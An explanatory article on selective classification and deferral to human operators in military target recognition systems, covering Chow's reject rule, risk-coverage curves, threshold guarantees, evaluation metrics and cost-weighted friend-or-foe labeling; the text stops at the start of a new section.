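# Selective classification and deferral to human operators in military recognition systems

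## What a recognition system does when it declines to decide

Automatic target recognition software finds and labels objects of military interest in sensor data, such as a tank in a thermal image or a missile launcher in a radar picture. The simplest recognizers label everything they find. More cautious ones label an object only when the evidence is strong enough, and leave the rest to a human analyst or another sensor. Statisticians call this selective classification, or classification with a reject option. It is usually called deferral when a person takes over the unlabeled cases.

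Deferral matters to the military because combat identification requires both confidence and speed. Turnbaugh (2009), in *A Hybrid Template-Based Composite Classification System*, a dissertation from the US Air Force Institute of Technology, quotes a definition that requires forces to characterize an object accurately enough to permit "high confidence, timely application of tactical military options". A crew that waits for a better look gains confidence but loses time, and a recognizer that withholds a label leaves the crew with that choice.

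### From sensor data to a label

Most recognizers work in stages. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2025) traces the classic design to Lincoln Laboratory, a US defense research center, in 1993. (SAR is synthetic aperture radar, which builds a detailed picture of the ground from the echoes that a moving aircraft or satellite collects, in nearly any weather.) A prescreener quickly scans a large scene, discards regions that plainly hold no target and passes on small image patches. A discriminator examines each patch in more detail and removes false alarms caused by natural clutter. A classifier then measures features of each remaining object, such as its outline or the pattern of its strongest reflections, and assigns it a category.

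The category can be coarse or fine. *Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology for military target acquisition tasks* (Ratches, 2011) describes the levels that Army researchers use. Detection separates a target from clutter, classification separates tracked vehicles from wheeled ones, recognition separates a tank from a truck, and identification separates an American M1 tank from a Soviet-designed T-72. A still finer level, "fingerprinting", picks out one particular vehicle, such as the car whose occupants planted a bomb. The meanings of these terms vary between programs. *Definitions and Performance Measures*, a textbook chapter on evaluating target recognizers, gives the example of a program about people on foot, in which "identified" meant only that the person carried a large weapon rather than a length of lumber or a farm tool.

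At each rung, the classifier compares its measurements with stored examples or models of known targets and gives every class a score. A tank might score 0.8, a truck 0.15 and an armored personnel carrier 0.05. The scores at one rung add up to 1. Under certain conditions, each score estimates the posterior probability, which is the probability of that class given the sensor data and the prior. The prior is the probability of each class before any sensor data, based on how common the class is. Designers often assume that all classes are equally common, and they assume that the training data resemble the data in use.

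The assumed prior probability of each class can matter a great deal. Suppose a system knows only two classes, hostile and friendly, assumes equal numbers of each, and gives an aircraft a score of 0.8 for hostile. The sensor reading is then four times as probable from a hostile aircraft as from a friendly one. In airspace where one aircraft in ten is hostile, the odds are 4 to 9, and the probability that this aircraft is hostile is about 0.31. A score that would justify a label in one theater would therefore call for a second look in another.

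### Declaring and abstaining

*Definitions and Performance Measures* defines a declaration as a decision to provide a label. An abstention is a decision not to provide one, which Air Force writers call a non-declaration and statisticians call a rejection. A system usually abstains when its score falls below a threshold. Statisticians derive the best threshold from the losses assigned to errors and abstentions.

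A system can declare a label at one level of detail and abstain at the next. It may declare "T-72" but not the version, or "tank" but not the type. Many target lists also include the label "other", which is a declaration rather than an abstention. At the level of tank types, it means that the object is a tank of a type not on the list, and this can be wrong. A target missed by the prescreener is also different from an abstention, because there is no unlabeled detection to send to an analyst. If a prescreener finds 90 percent of the targets and the classifier declares a label on 80 percent of those, only 72 percent of the targets end up with a label.

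Two rates describe a system that abstains. The declaration rate is the share of cases on which it declares a label (machine-learning researchers call this coverage). The selective risk is the error rate among the declared cases. In a forced-decision test, the system must label every case, so its declaration rate is 100 percent and its selective risk is the ordinary error rate.

### A worked example

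Suppose a recognizer examines 1,000 objects, 400 hostile and 600 friendly. If it must label all of them, it gets 120 wrong. With a threshold, it declares 800 and gets 40 wrong. The 200 it withholds include the other 80 it would have mislabeled. The confusion matrix below compares the reported labels with the true identities. The split between hostile and friendly errors is invented for illustration.

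| Reported label | Forced decision: truly hostile | Forced decision: truly friendly | With threshold: truly hostile | With threshold: truly friendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 350 | 70 | 300 | 25 |
| Friendly | 50 | 530 | 15 | 460 |
| Not declared | 0 | 0 | 85 | 115 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 400 | 600 |

The first two rows contain the declarations and the third contains the abstentions. Deferrals are the abstentions that go to a person. The declaration rate is the number of declarations divided by the number of objects, 800 / 1,000, or 80 percent. The selective risk is the share of declarations with wrong labels, (25 + 15) / 800, or 5 percent. Raising the threshold moves objects from the first two rows into the third.

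The same classifier, with the same scores, can be given three different accuracies. When forced to decide on every object, it is right on 880 of 1,000, or 88 percent. With the threshold, it declares 800 objects and is right on 760 of them, which is 95 percent of the declared objects but only 76 percent of all objects. A supplier could quote 95 percent and a critic 76 percent, and both would be arithmetically correct. A buyer who compares the 95 percent with a rival's forced-decision 88 percent is comparing two different quantities. The textbook definition of the probability of correct classification (objects correctly classified, divided by objects classified) is ambiguous here, because a reader can count a withheld object as classified or leave it out. A supplier could also meet a requirement that specifies only the 95 percent by having the system declare fewer objects.

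The threshold was useful because the classifier's errors were concentrated among low-scoring objects. If the system had labeled the 200 objects it withheld, it would have mislabeled 80 of them, an error rate of 40 percent, compared with 5 percent among the 800 it declared. Withholding 200 objects at random would have removed only about 24 errors and left the error rate among the remaining 800 at about 12 percent.

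Deferring cases to an analyst improves overall accuracy only if the analyst labels them more accurately than the system would have. Suppose a system that would label 880 of 1,000 cases correctly instead defers 200 of them and gets 760 of the other 800 right. If the analyst labels 180 of the deferred cases correctly, the total rises to 940. If the analyst gets 120 right, the total is 880, the same as without deferral, and the analyst has spent time on all 200 cases. If the analyst gets only 100 right, the total falls to 860.

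Laine (2005), in *Optimization of Automatic Target Recognition with a Reject Option*, another Air Force Institute of Technology dissertation, distinguished two further ways of reading the matrix. An engineer starts from the true identity and asks what share of hostile objects received the label "hostile". The threshold lowers that share from 350 of 400 (87.5 percent) to 300 of 400 (75 percent). A warfighter has only the label and needs to know how often "hostile" is correct. The threshold raises that share from 350 of 420 (83 percent) to 300 of 325 (92 percent). Laine called the engineer's reading horizontal and the warfighter's vertical, which suits the usual layout with true identities in the rows; in the table above, the directions are swapped. A test report that gives only one of the two readings can make the threshold look entirely beneficial or entirely harmful.

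*Automatic Target Recognition* (Dougherty 2005), the report of a US Air Force Scientific Advisory Board study, shows the same pattern in real results from radar recognizers tested on images with a resolution of 0.3 meters. With the detection threshold set to find 90 percent of the targets, the algorithms of the time identified target types with 85 percent accuracy. With the threshold set to find 50 percent, only the easier targets remained, and accuracy rose to as much as 95 percent. If those rates apply to the targets found, then out of 200 targets the looser setting yields 153 correct identifications and the stricter one at most 95. The stricter setting also reduced false alarms from clutter from about one per square kilometer to 0.02, and the share of non-target vehicles labeled as targets from 50 to 10 percent. These systems abstained by not reporting a detection, so the targets they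 missed did not even appear in a "not declared" row.

### Where a withheld case goes

When a recognition system declines to decide, it most often passes the case to a person. Dougherty's panel concluded that recognizers could aid pilots and image analysts but could not replace their judgment. Analysts' time is limited, however, and the system can instead pass the case to another sensor. In what Dougherty calls alert/confirm cueing, a sensor with wide, coarse coverage sends a location to a sensor with a narrow, sharp view. This needs little bandwidth because only the location is sent. A recognizer can also keep collecting observations until it has enough evidence to decide, an approach studied in *Markov Sequential Pattern Recognition*, a Sandia National Laboratories report by Koch, Haschke and Malone (2004).

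Sometimes nothing happens after a system declines to decide. In the worked example, 85 hostile objects carry no label. If one of them is a missile launcher and nobody looks again, it remains free to fire. If a friendly vehicle has no label, a nervous crew may take that as a sign of danger. Turnbaugh distinguishes systems in which a human makes the final identification from autonomous ones that act without human intervention. An autonomous weapon in its last seconds of flight has nobody to defer to, so its designers have to decide beforehand what it will do when it abstains.

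Ratches considers faster target acquisition the main value of a recognizer to a weapon system, and he cites tests in which machine aid cut acquisition time by about a factor of ten. Each withheld decision loses some of that time saving. But he also points out that firing at a false target reveals the shooter's position, and that ground crews who get too many false alarms may switch the aid off.

### The early case for reporting confidence

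Target-recognition research focused first on labels and only later on the confidence behind them. Ross, Westerkamp and colleagues (2002), in *Performance measures for summarizing confusion matrices*, compared the advantages and disadvantages of the summary figures that Air Force programs then drew from their test results. At about the same time, Sandia researchers wrote in *An informative confidence metric for ATR* that the field had concentrated on declaration and generally neglected the need for a clear measure of confidence. They argued that image analysts need a reliability estimate with each declaration to get the most value from it. They also found that seemingly similar recognizers could differ fundamentally in their ability to identify targets with high confidence.

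A forced-decision test does not measure whether abstaining would make a system more accurate. Two systems can each get 120 of 1,000 objects wrong on such a test, while one gives low confidence scores to 80 of its errors and the other's errors are spread evenly across high and low scores. Withholding decisions below a score threshold lowers the first system's error rate on the remaining objects but not the second's.

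Engineers often used the word "confidence" for the score, which caused trouble. *Definitions and Performance Measures* reserves the word for uncertainty about the score. For example, there might be an 80 percent probability that the true score of a T-72 lies between 0.7 and 0.9. Testers sometimes put similar bounds around a recognizer's overall performance results, generally without the rigorous statistical model needed to justify them. Those bounds would apply only to a closed, carefully designed experiment.

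Several dissertations and theses at the Air Force Institute of Technology then modeled non-declaration mathematically. Mindrup, in *An Investigation of the Effects of Correlation*, allowed both single sensors and their combined output to abstain, and wrote a cost function that covered wrong labels and non-declarations together. Laine avoided explicit costs for wrong labels by searching for the thresholds and sensor combinations that gave the most correct target labels while keeping errors and rejections within set limits. The journal article *A mathematical framework to optimize ATR systems with non-declarations and sensor fusion* (2008) explains that the cost of mistaking hostile for friendly, or the reverse, may be very high and is hard to estimate. Setting limits still involves a judgment about costs, since an officer who caps rejections at 20 percent implicitly decides how much a rejection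 matters.

Albrecht's *Combat Identification with Sequential Observations, Rejection Option, and Out-of-Library Targets* (2005) used the same kind of framework to test how precisely a system's thresholds must be set. In some of the experiments, 25 percent of the possible threshold settings were acceptable for one type of classifier, compared with 1 percent for a classifier that matched objects to stored templates. A small mistake in setting the template-based classifier's threshold is therefore likely to break one of the limits. By 2009, Turnbaugh was reporting separate results for forced-decision and non-declaration experiments on the same radar data.

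A single score also hides why the system is unsure. Farrell (2022), in *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification*, argued that automated identification must convey uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance to the warfighter. Belief models do this by giving each class two numbers. Belief measures the evidence that specifically supports the class, and plausibility adds the evidence that might support it. Strong but conflicting evidence might give "hostile" a belief of 0.45 and a plausibility of 0.55, while no evidence at all gives a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1. Both cases reduce to a single betting probability of 0.5, but an operator would want to treat them differently, since new data will probably help more when there is no evidence than when the evidence conflicts.

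In 2011 Ratches judged that the available recognition performance fell largely short of military requirements, and added that nobody could publish precise current figures in an unclassified journal. Research has since moved to deep learning and, most recently, to large general-purpose models trained on many kinds of imagery. Zhou and colleagues, who survey some 260 contributions up to 2026, still find deployment in real operational environments challenging. Their review covers published work on still radar images, so it is weak evidence about fielded systems. They propose judging a recognizer on accuracy, generalization to new targets and sensors, robustness and computing efficiency, but do not include the ability to withhold a label when appropriate.

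## Chow's rule and the risk-coverage curve

A recognition system that can abstain needs a justified threshold for doing so. Chow (1957) gave the classic justification while designing a machine to read printed characters. He treated recognition as statistical inference and assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct recognitions. The best design minimizes the expected loss under these weights, which also determine the threshold.

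### Deriving the rule

In the simplest weighting, a correct declaration has a loss of 0, a wrong one has a loss of 1, and an abstention has a loss of c, a number between 0 and 1. If the most probable class has posterior probability m given the sensor reading, declaring it has an expected loss of 1 − m, and no other label has a lower expected loss. Declaring is therefore better than abstaining when 1 − m is smaller than c. Chow's rule is to declare the most probable class when its posterior is at least 1 − c, and to abstain otherwise. At exactly 1 − c, the two choices have the same expected loss.

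Setting c = 0.2 means treating one wrong label as equal to five abstentions, and it gives a threshold of 0.8. If an object has a posterior of 0.9 for "tank", declaring has an expected loss of 0.1 and abstaining has a loss of 0.2, so the system declares. If the posterior is 0.7, the expected loss of declaring is 0.3, so the system abstains. The decision is the same whether the remaining 0.3 belongs to one rival class or is spread over ten.

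The prior affects the decision through the posterior. With two classes and c = 0.2, the system declares "hostile" when the posterior for hostile is at least 0.8, declares "friendly" when it is at most 0.2, and abstains in between. If hostile and friendly aircraft are equally common, a likelihood ratio of 4 is enough for "hostile" and a ratio of 1/4 is enough for "friendly". If only one aircraft in ten is hostile, "hostile" requires a likelihood ratio of 36, while any ratio up to 2.25 produces "friendly", so a reading twice as probable from a hostile aircraft as from a friendly one would be labelled "friendly".

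Chow's rule is optimal because it makes the choice with the lower expected cost for each sensor reading. The overall expected cost is the average of these costs over all readings, and the decision on one reading does not change the cost of another, so no other rule can achieve a lower average.

The rule also gives the fewest expected errors for the share of cases it withholds. A rule that withholds the same share but picks different cases must declare some that Chow's rule withholds, each with an error probability above c. It must also withhold an equal share that Chow's rule declares, each with an error probability of c or less. Its expected number of errors is therefore higher.

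The cost c must include every consequence of deferring a case, including the analyst's errors and time. If an analyst mislabels 10 percent of the deferred cases, and the analyst's time on each is worth 0.05 of an error, then c is 0.15 and the threshold is 0.85. The rule assumes that c is the same for every case, which is false if analysts find some objects much easier to identify than others. With two classes, the higher posterior is never below 0.5, so a system with c = 0.5 or more never abstains.

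Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) make the same comparison for language models in *Knowing When to Quit*. Their rule stops a model partway through a long answer when the estimated probability of a correct final answer falls below r, the fixed reward for stopping. A correct answer has a reward of 1 and a wrong answer 0, so r = 0.8 gives Chow's rule with c = 0.2, applied again after every piece of text. On a set of olympiad mathematics problems, one model was right 43 percent of the time when it answered everything. When the rule stopped 90 percent of its attempts, 91 percent of the completed answers were right.

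### When the posteriors are only estimates

The proof that Chow's rule is optimal uses the true posteriors, but a real recognizer has only estimates from training data. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) showed in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* that a single threshold can then be suboptimal. They assumed that the estimates are good where two classes are well separated and poor where the classes overlap, which is also where most abstentions occur.

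Suppose that the correct threshold is 0.8 and that, near the boundary between tanks and trucks, a recognizer overstates the posterior for "tank" by 0.1 and understates the posterior for "truck" by 0.1. The system will declare an object with an estimated posterior of 0.85 for "tank", although the true value is 0.75 and it should withhold the object. It will withhold an object with an estimated posterior of 0.75 for "truck", although the true value is 0.85 and it should declare the object. Raising the threshold corrects the mistakes on tanks but adds to those on trucks, and lowering it does the reverse, so no single threshold gives the right decisions for both.

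Fumera and his co-authors propose one threshold per class. In the example, a threshold of 0.9 for "tank" and 0.7 for "truck" gives exactly the decisions that Chow's rule would make with the true posteriors. They state that, for any abstention rate, some set of class thresholds is at least as accurate as the single threshold. Accuracy can always be matched by giving every class the same threshold, but any gain depends on the estimates being biased differently for different classes.

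To find the thresholds, they started with values so low that the system withheld nothing. At each step they tried raising each threshold and kept the change that raised accuracy most per additional abstention, stopping at a preset limit on abstentions. This search may not find the best set of thresholds. They tested it on 10,944 pixels from optical and radar images of farmland near Feltwell, in the United Kingdom, with five classes such as potatoes and bare soil. Separate thresholds for each class gave higher accuracy than a single threshold for both a nearest-neighbor classifier and a neural network, at abstention rates up to 20 percent. They chose the thresholds on the same test data used for the comparison. Five adjustable thresholds will nearly always look better than one under those conditions, so the experiment illustrates the idea but does not measure how much it helps on new data.

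Class thresholds can correct a bias that affects every object with a given label, but not one that varies within a class, as when a recognizer overstates its posterior for tanks seen from the front and understates it for tanks seen from the side. Setting them also requires labeled examples of each class, which are scarce for rare target types. *Learning When to Say "I Don't Know"* (2022) still uses class thresholds, and describes a method that learns them from data without requiring the user to fix a cost or a cap in advance.

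Rare classes are a separate reason to move away from a single threshold, even when the posteriors are exact. In *Efficient Methods for Selective Classification under Balanced Error Rate*, Castro, da Silva and Silva (2025) studied an error measure that averages the error rates of the individual classes, so that a class with 20 objects counts as much as one with 980. In a simulation where they could calculate the true posteriors and one class made up 10 percent of the cases, Chow's rule did worse on this measure than all the methods designed for it. One of those methods withholds the same fraction of cases under each predicted label.

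This result is consistent with Chow's proof, which counts every error equally, but it matters when a recognizer must find a few missile launchers among hundreds of trucks. The low prior lowers the posterior for "launcher", so a single threshold may withhold decisions on nearly every launcher while the overall error rate stays low.

### Selective risk, coverage and the curve

The formal definitions come from a 2010 paper by Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, restate them as follows. A selective classifier is a pair of functions (f, g). For a sensor reading x, f(x) is a label, and g(x) is 1 if the system declares it and 0 if the system abstains. Let ℓ(f(x), y) be the loss when the true class is y, here 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Then

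coverage: φ(f, g) = E[g(x)]

selective risk: R(f, g) = E[ℓ(f(x), y) · g(x)] / φ(f, g)

where E is the average over the whole population of cases. Coverage is the declaration rate. In a test, counts replace the averages. The risk-coverage curve gives the selective risk at each declaration rate.

Extending the earlier example of 1,000 objects produces a risk-coverage curve. The system ranks the objects by score and declares from the top of the list downward. The first two rows below repeat the forced decision and the threshold from that example, and the other two add stricter thresholds with invented results. The last three columns give the total cost, in units of one error, for different values of c.

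| Objects declared | Wrong declarations | Declaration rate | Selective risk | Cost if c = 0.1 | Cost if c = 0.2 | Cost if c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 120 | 100% | 12% | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 800 | 40 | 80% | 5% | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| 600 | 12 | 60% | 2% | 52 | 92 | 212 |
| 400 | 4 | 40% | 1% | 64 | 124 | 304 |

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against the declaration rate. The curve is almost flat between declaration rates of 40 and 60 percent, where the risk rises from 1 to 2 percent. The risk reaches 5 percent at a declaration rate of 80 percent, then climbs steeply to 12 percent at 100 percent, the forced decision. If the scores contained no information about errors, the curve would be a horizontal line at 12 percent.

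The curve's steepness depends on the error rate of the objects added at each step. Going from 600 to 800 declarations adds 200 objects with 28 errors, an error rate of 14 percent, while the last 200 objects have an error rate of 40 percent. Under Chow's rule with c = 0.2, the system declares the first group and withholds the second. This gives 800 declarations, the row with the lowest value in that column of the table. With c = 0.1 the system should stop at 600, and with c = 0.5 it should declare everything.

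### Three ways to state the problem

A commander may be unable to say what an abstention costs. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, point out that the cost of an error and the cost of an abstention may come in different physical units, such as lives and minutes. Instead of specifying these costs, designers can cap the selective risk and declare as many cases as possible under the cap, or cap the abstention rate and minimize the selective risk.

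Franc and his colleagues, extending a 2019 paper by Franc and Prusa, proved that the cost-based version and both capped versions lead to the same kind of rule when the designer knows the true probability distribution. The system picks the label with the lowest expected loss for each reading and declares it only if that loss is below a threshold. The rule also holds when errors have unequal costs, because it uses expected loss instead of the error probability. The versions differ only in their thresholds. The cost-based version uses c, and the capped versions use a value that the designer has to calculate from the cap and the distribution.

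In the example, an officer gets 800 declarations and 200 abstentions by fixing c anywhere between 0.14 and 0.40, capping selective risk at 5 percent, or capping abstentions at 20 percent. In optimization theory, the penalty that such a cap puts on each abstention is called a Lagrange multiplier. *AbstainGNN* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which trains networks to classify structures such as molecules, uses such a multiplier to turn a minimum declaration rate into a penalty for each abstention.

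A cap on selective risk limits only an average. Under the 5 percent cap, the system declares the 200 objects between the 600 and 800 marks even though 14 percent of those labels are wrong, because the easier objects higher on the list bring the average down. In Franc and his colleagues' formula, the threshold on an individual case is never stricter than the cap on the average, and is usually looser. A crew that receives one of these labels and knows only that the system has a 5 percent selective risk will trust the label too much.

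If many objects have the same expected loss, the abstention cap can fall partway through the tied group, and the optimal rule then declares some of those objects at random. For example, if the 200 objects with a 14 percent error rate all have the same score and the abstention cap is 30 percent, the system should declare 100 of them, chosen at random. The cost-based version never needs random selection, because declaring and abstaining have the same expected cost at the boundary. With finely graded scores, ties are rare enough to ignore.

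The three versions are equivalent only when the distribution is known. When it isn't, either cap requires only that the scores rank the cases correctly, because the designer can find the cutoff by counting on test data. Chow's threshold of 1 − c also requires calibrated scores, so that objects scoring 0.8 are classified correctly 80 percent of the time. If the mix of objects changes, Chow's threshold stays at 1 − c as long as the system updates its posteriors, but a capped system needs a new cutoff.

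### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

A recognizer that made 40 errors in 800 test declarations might do worse on the next 800, both by chance and because the designer chose the threshold partly for its good test result. Geifman and El-Yaniv built a procedure that accounts for both effects. The user supplies a trained classifier, a score, a set of labeled cases, a target for the selective risk, and a small probability δ of missing that target.

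The procedure sorts the labeled cases by score and finds the threshold by binary search. At each step it sets the threshold at a case in the middle of the remaining range, counts the errors among the cases above it, and computes an upper bound on the true selective risk. This bound is the error rate at which there would be only a small chance of seeing so few errors. If the bound is below the target, the next step tries a lower threshold, which declares more cases. Otherwise it tries a higher one. Because the search tests several thresholds, the procedure divides δ by the number of steps (ten for 1,000 cases), so that the chance of any bound failing stays below δ.

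The bound can be far above the observed error rate when the test is small. In the sample of 1,000 with 800 declarations and 40 errors, the observed selective risk is 5 percent, but the upper bound at δ = 0.001 is about 8.5 percent. Accepting a 5 percent chance that the bound fails, instead of 0.1 percent, lowers it to about 7.3 percent. To guarantee a risk of at most 1 percent at δ = 0.001, the recognizer would need about 917 declarations without an error.

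In 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv used much larger samples, with roughly 25,000 images from ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, to set the thresholds and another 25,000 to check them. Their network declared almost 60 percent of the images with an error rate guaranteed, with probability 99.9 percent, to be at most 2 percent. That result counts a declaration as right if the true class is among the network's five best guesses, but a target recognizer is rarely allowed five guesses. When only the best guess counted, the same network declared 26 percent of the images at a target error rate of 2 percent, 49 percent at 5 percent, and 65 percent at 10 percent. The measured error stayed below the bound in every reported test. The networks are long out of date, but the procedure works with any classifier.

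Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two scores, the network's highest class score and the variation in its output over many runs with random parts switched off. On ImageNet, at a declaration rate of 60 percent, the error rate was 10 percent with the class score and over 20 percent with the variation score. The guarantee holds for either score, but a poor score makes the system abstain more to reach the same target, and with a very poor one the final bound can miss the target by a wide margin.

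The guarantee assumes that the labeled cases are independent draws from the same population that the system will encounter in use. Military test data often violate both parts of this assumption. Images of one tank from a single flight are not independent, so a thousand images of ten vehicles support a much weaker bound than the formula gives. The population changes when the system moves from a test range to a theater, or when an enemy fields a vehicle that was not in the system's data, and the guarantee no longer applies.

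Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the average error rate over all declared cases. The error rate on missile launchers can be far higher than on trucks, and there is no separate limit on how often friendly objects are labeled hostile. Geifman and El-Yaniv list control over false positives and false negatives as future work. The guarantee also sets no minimum declaration rate. Because δ applies to one run of the procedure, a program office that tries seven target error rates and reports the most favorable result should divide δ by seven.

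### Why real classifiers fall short of the ideal curve

A guarantee limits the error at one point on the curve but does not improve the curve. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) asked how far real curves are from the ideal one, which comes from a score that ranks every correct label above every wrong one. In the example, the recognizer labels 880 of the 1,000 objects correctly. With ideal ranking, it could declare 880 objects without error, and at a declaration rate of 90 percent its selective risk would be 20 / 900, or 2.2 percent. At 80 percent, the real selective risk is 5 percent and the ideal is zero. The two curves meet at 100 percent because the recognizer then declares every object, whatever its score.

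Rabanser and Papernot bound this gap by a sum of five terms:

- Bayes noise is uncertainty that no algorithm could remove, as when two vehicles produce the same radar image at the available resolution.
- Approximation error arises when the classifier is too limited to match the best possible one.
- Ranking error arises when the score places some wrong labels above correct ones.
- Statistical noise comes from a finite test set. Four times as many cases halve it.
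- A remainder covers imperfect training and differences between the training data and the data in use.

Part of the gap comes from Bayes noise rather than from the recognizer. If the 200 lowest-scoring objects in the example really have posteriors of 0.6, no score based on the same sensor data could separate the 80 errors from the 120 correct labels, so even Chow's rule with perfect posteriors would fall short of the ideal curve. Better software could not close this part of the gap, though a better sensor might.

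Their most practical finding is that calibration, the adjustment of scores to match observed accuracy, does not change the risk-coverage curve if it preserves the order of the scores. Suppose a recognizer is overconfident, and its identifications are correct 80 percent of the time for objects scoring 0.9 and 65 percent of the time for objects scoring 0.8. Calibration replaces 0.9 with 0.8 and 0.8 with 0.65. The objects stay in the same order, so at any given declaration rate the system withholds declarations on the same objects and makes the same errors.

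Calibration still matters a great deal for Chow's rule. With c = 0.2 and the original scores, this recognizer gives a score of 0.8 to objects with a 35 percent chance of error, so it declares them. After calibration it withholds them. Calibration therefore moves the system to the right point on its existing curve, but improving the curve requires a better ordering of objects by score. A supplier who improves calibration and advertises better selective performance should be able to say whether the operating point or the curve has improved.

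Rabanser and Papernot tested this on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in 100 classes, with three networks of different sizes. Temperature scaling, a common adjustment, divides the raw class scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. It made the scores much better calibrated but left the gap almost unchanged, though it can reorder cases slightly when there are more than two classes. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap most, because the average ranks cases differently from any one of the networks. Running five networks may take too much computing power for a small aircraft.

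One way to check whether a model's score can be improved is to train a second model to predict, from the first model's internal data, which labels will be wrong. If the second model spots errors better than the first model's score does, the score's ordering can be improved. If not, the remaining gap probably has other causes.

Their analysis has limits for military use. The five terms influence one another, so a tester cannot divide a measured gap neatly among them. A larger network, for example, often reduces both approximation and ranking error. The main experiments used synthetic data and ordinary image benchmarks, with no military radar or thermal imagery. The theory also weights all errors equally, and Rabanser and Papernot say that unequal weights would require a new version of the ideal curve.

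### Summarizing a curve in one number

Researchers who compare many scoring methods usually want a single figure. The most common is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which averages the selective risk over all declaration rates. A lower AURC is better. In the example it is about 0.03, compared with 0.12 if the scores were random.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argued that this average gives too much weight to a few errors with very high scores. If the highest-scoring of 1,000 objects has the wrong label, the selective risk is 100 percent when the system declares only that object, and that error alone still makes the risk 10 percent when it declares ten. The error adds almost eleven times as much to the AURC as an error at rank 500, even though no useful threshold would remove it, while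 a threshold in the middle of the list would remove the error at rank 500.

"Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems" proposes replacing selective risk with generalized risk, the number of wrong declarations divided by all cases, including the withheld ones. The area under the curve of generalized risk against coverage is the AUGRC. It weights each error in proportion to the share of thresholds at which the system would declare it, so an error at the top of the list counts about twice as much as one at rank 500. In the example the AUGRC is about 0.024, so the recognizer makes about 24 wrong declarations per 1,000 objects on average across all thresholds.

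The AUGRC also has a simple formula. If acc is the forced-decision accuracy, and AUROC_f is the probability that a randomly chosen correct label has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, then

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC_f) · acc · (1 − acc) + ½ (1 − acc)²

With an accuracy of 0.88, random scores give 0.06 and perfect ranking gives 0.0072. Under the formula, the value improves whenever accuracy or ranking improves and the other stays the same, which is not always true of the AURC.

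Traub and colleagues compared 13 scoring methods on six image datasets. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three methods on five of them. On one dataset, a method scored better on AURC than a rival with higher accuracy and better ranking. A handful of high-scoring errors, out of 446, caused this reversal, and the images involved were ambiguous or mislabeled. Military test sets also contain labeling mistakes, and a few of them could decide a competition judged on AURC. Rabanser and Papernot measured their gaps with a variant of AURC that keeps its weighting of errors, so their comparison of scoring methods might change somewhat under AUGRC.

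There is still a case for selective risk, the older quantity. A crew with a strict threshold receives few labels, so one confident mistake among them is a large share of what it sees. Traub and colleagues consider selective risk the right figure at a single threshold for somebody holding a declared label, but they object to averaging it over all thresholds.

Neither average describes the system in service, which will run at one threshold or within a narrow range. Suppose one recognizer has a selective risk of 12 percent in a forced decision and 5 percent at a declaration rate of 80 percent, while another has 14 percent and 3 percent. Their curves cross, so the ranking by area may depend on declaration rates that no unit would use. Traub and colleagues suggest computing the area over only the relevant part of the curve in such cases. A buyer who already knows the intended declaration rate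 can compare the selective risks at that rate.

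## Putting costs on fratricide, civilian misidentification, missed threats and delay

Selective risk and Chow's simplest weighting count every wrong label equally, but in air defense some errors are far worse than others. Firing on a friendly aircraft (fratricide) kills one's own crews, while failing to fire on a hostile one may lead to the loss of a ship or an airfield. Ralston (1999), in *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration*, assigned each error its own cost and derived thresholds from those costs. He wrote the paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that does research for the Pentagon.

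### Five labels and a table of costs

Ralston considered a unit that gathers evidence about an unidentified aircraft and assigns the aircraft one of five labels: "hostile", "unknown, assume enemy", "unknown, evaluated", "unknown, assume friend" or "friend". He took the list from a system then in development for the Navy's Aegis air defense ships. In general, only "hostile" leads directly to firing. Ralston calls all five labels declarations, but the three "unknown" labels work as graded abstentions, because the system reports which way the evidence leans without committing to "friend" or "hostile".

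Each label has one cost if the aircraft is a friend and another if it is hostile. In Ralston's illustration, labeling a friend "hostile" costs 1, the worst error in the table, and labeling it "friend" costs nothing. For a hostile aircraft the order reverses, and the worst label, "friend", costs somewhat less than 1. Ralston chose these values arbitrarily and wrote that real ones would be subjective judgments by command authorities about a specific time and place.

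The expected cost of labeling one aircraft is the loss function

L = p(F) · Σ p(d | F) · c(d | F) + p(H) · Σ p(d | H) · c(d | H)

Here p(F) and p(H) are the priors for friend and hostile, p(d | F) is the chance that a friend receives label d, c(d | F) is the cost of that label on a friend, and Σ is the sum over the five labels.

The boundary between two neighboring labels comes from comparing their expected costs for the same sensor reading. Choosing "hostile" over "unknown, assume enemy" adds harm if the aircraft is a friend and avoids harm if it is hostile. "Hostile" is cheaper when the likelihood ratio of the reading exceeds

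T = [p(F) / p(H)] × [c(hostile | F) − c(assume enemy | F)] / [c(assume enemy | H) − c(hostile | H)]

The first factor is the prior odds that the aircraft is a friend. The second is a cost ratio, the extra harm to friends divided by the harm avoided from hostiles. The other three boundaries have the same form, each using the costs of the two labels it separates.

T does not depend on the sensors, while the likelihood ratio of a reading depends only on them. Engineers can therefore measure the sensors, intelligence staff can estimate the prior, and commanders can set the costs, and none of them has to redo their work when another's changes. The separation also reduces the number of rules to choose from. If a system can produce 54 different readings and must call each one "hostile" or "friend", there are about 10¹⁶ possible rules. Ralston ranked the readings by likelihood ratio and showed that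 only 55 rules are worth considering, each of which calls every reading above some point in the ranking "hostile". No other rule can improve on one of these for one kind of error without doing worse on the other.

### Four sensors in a mostly friendly sky

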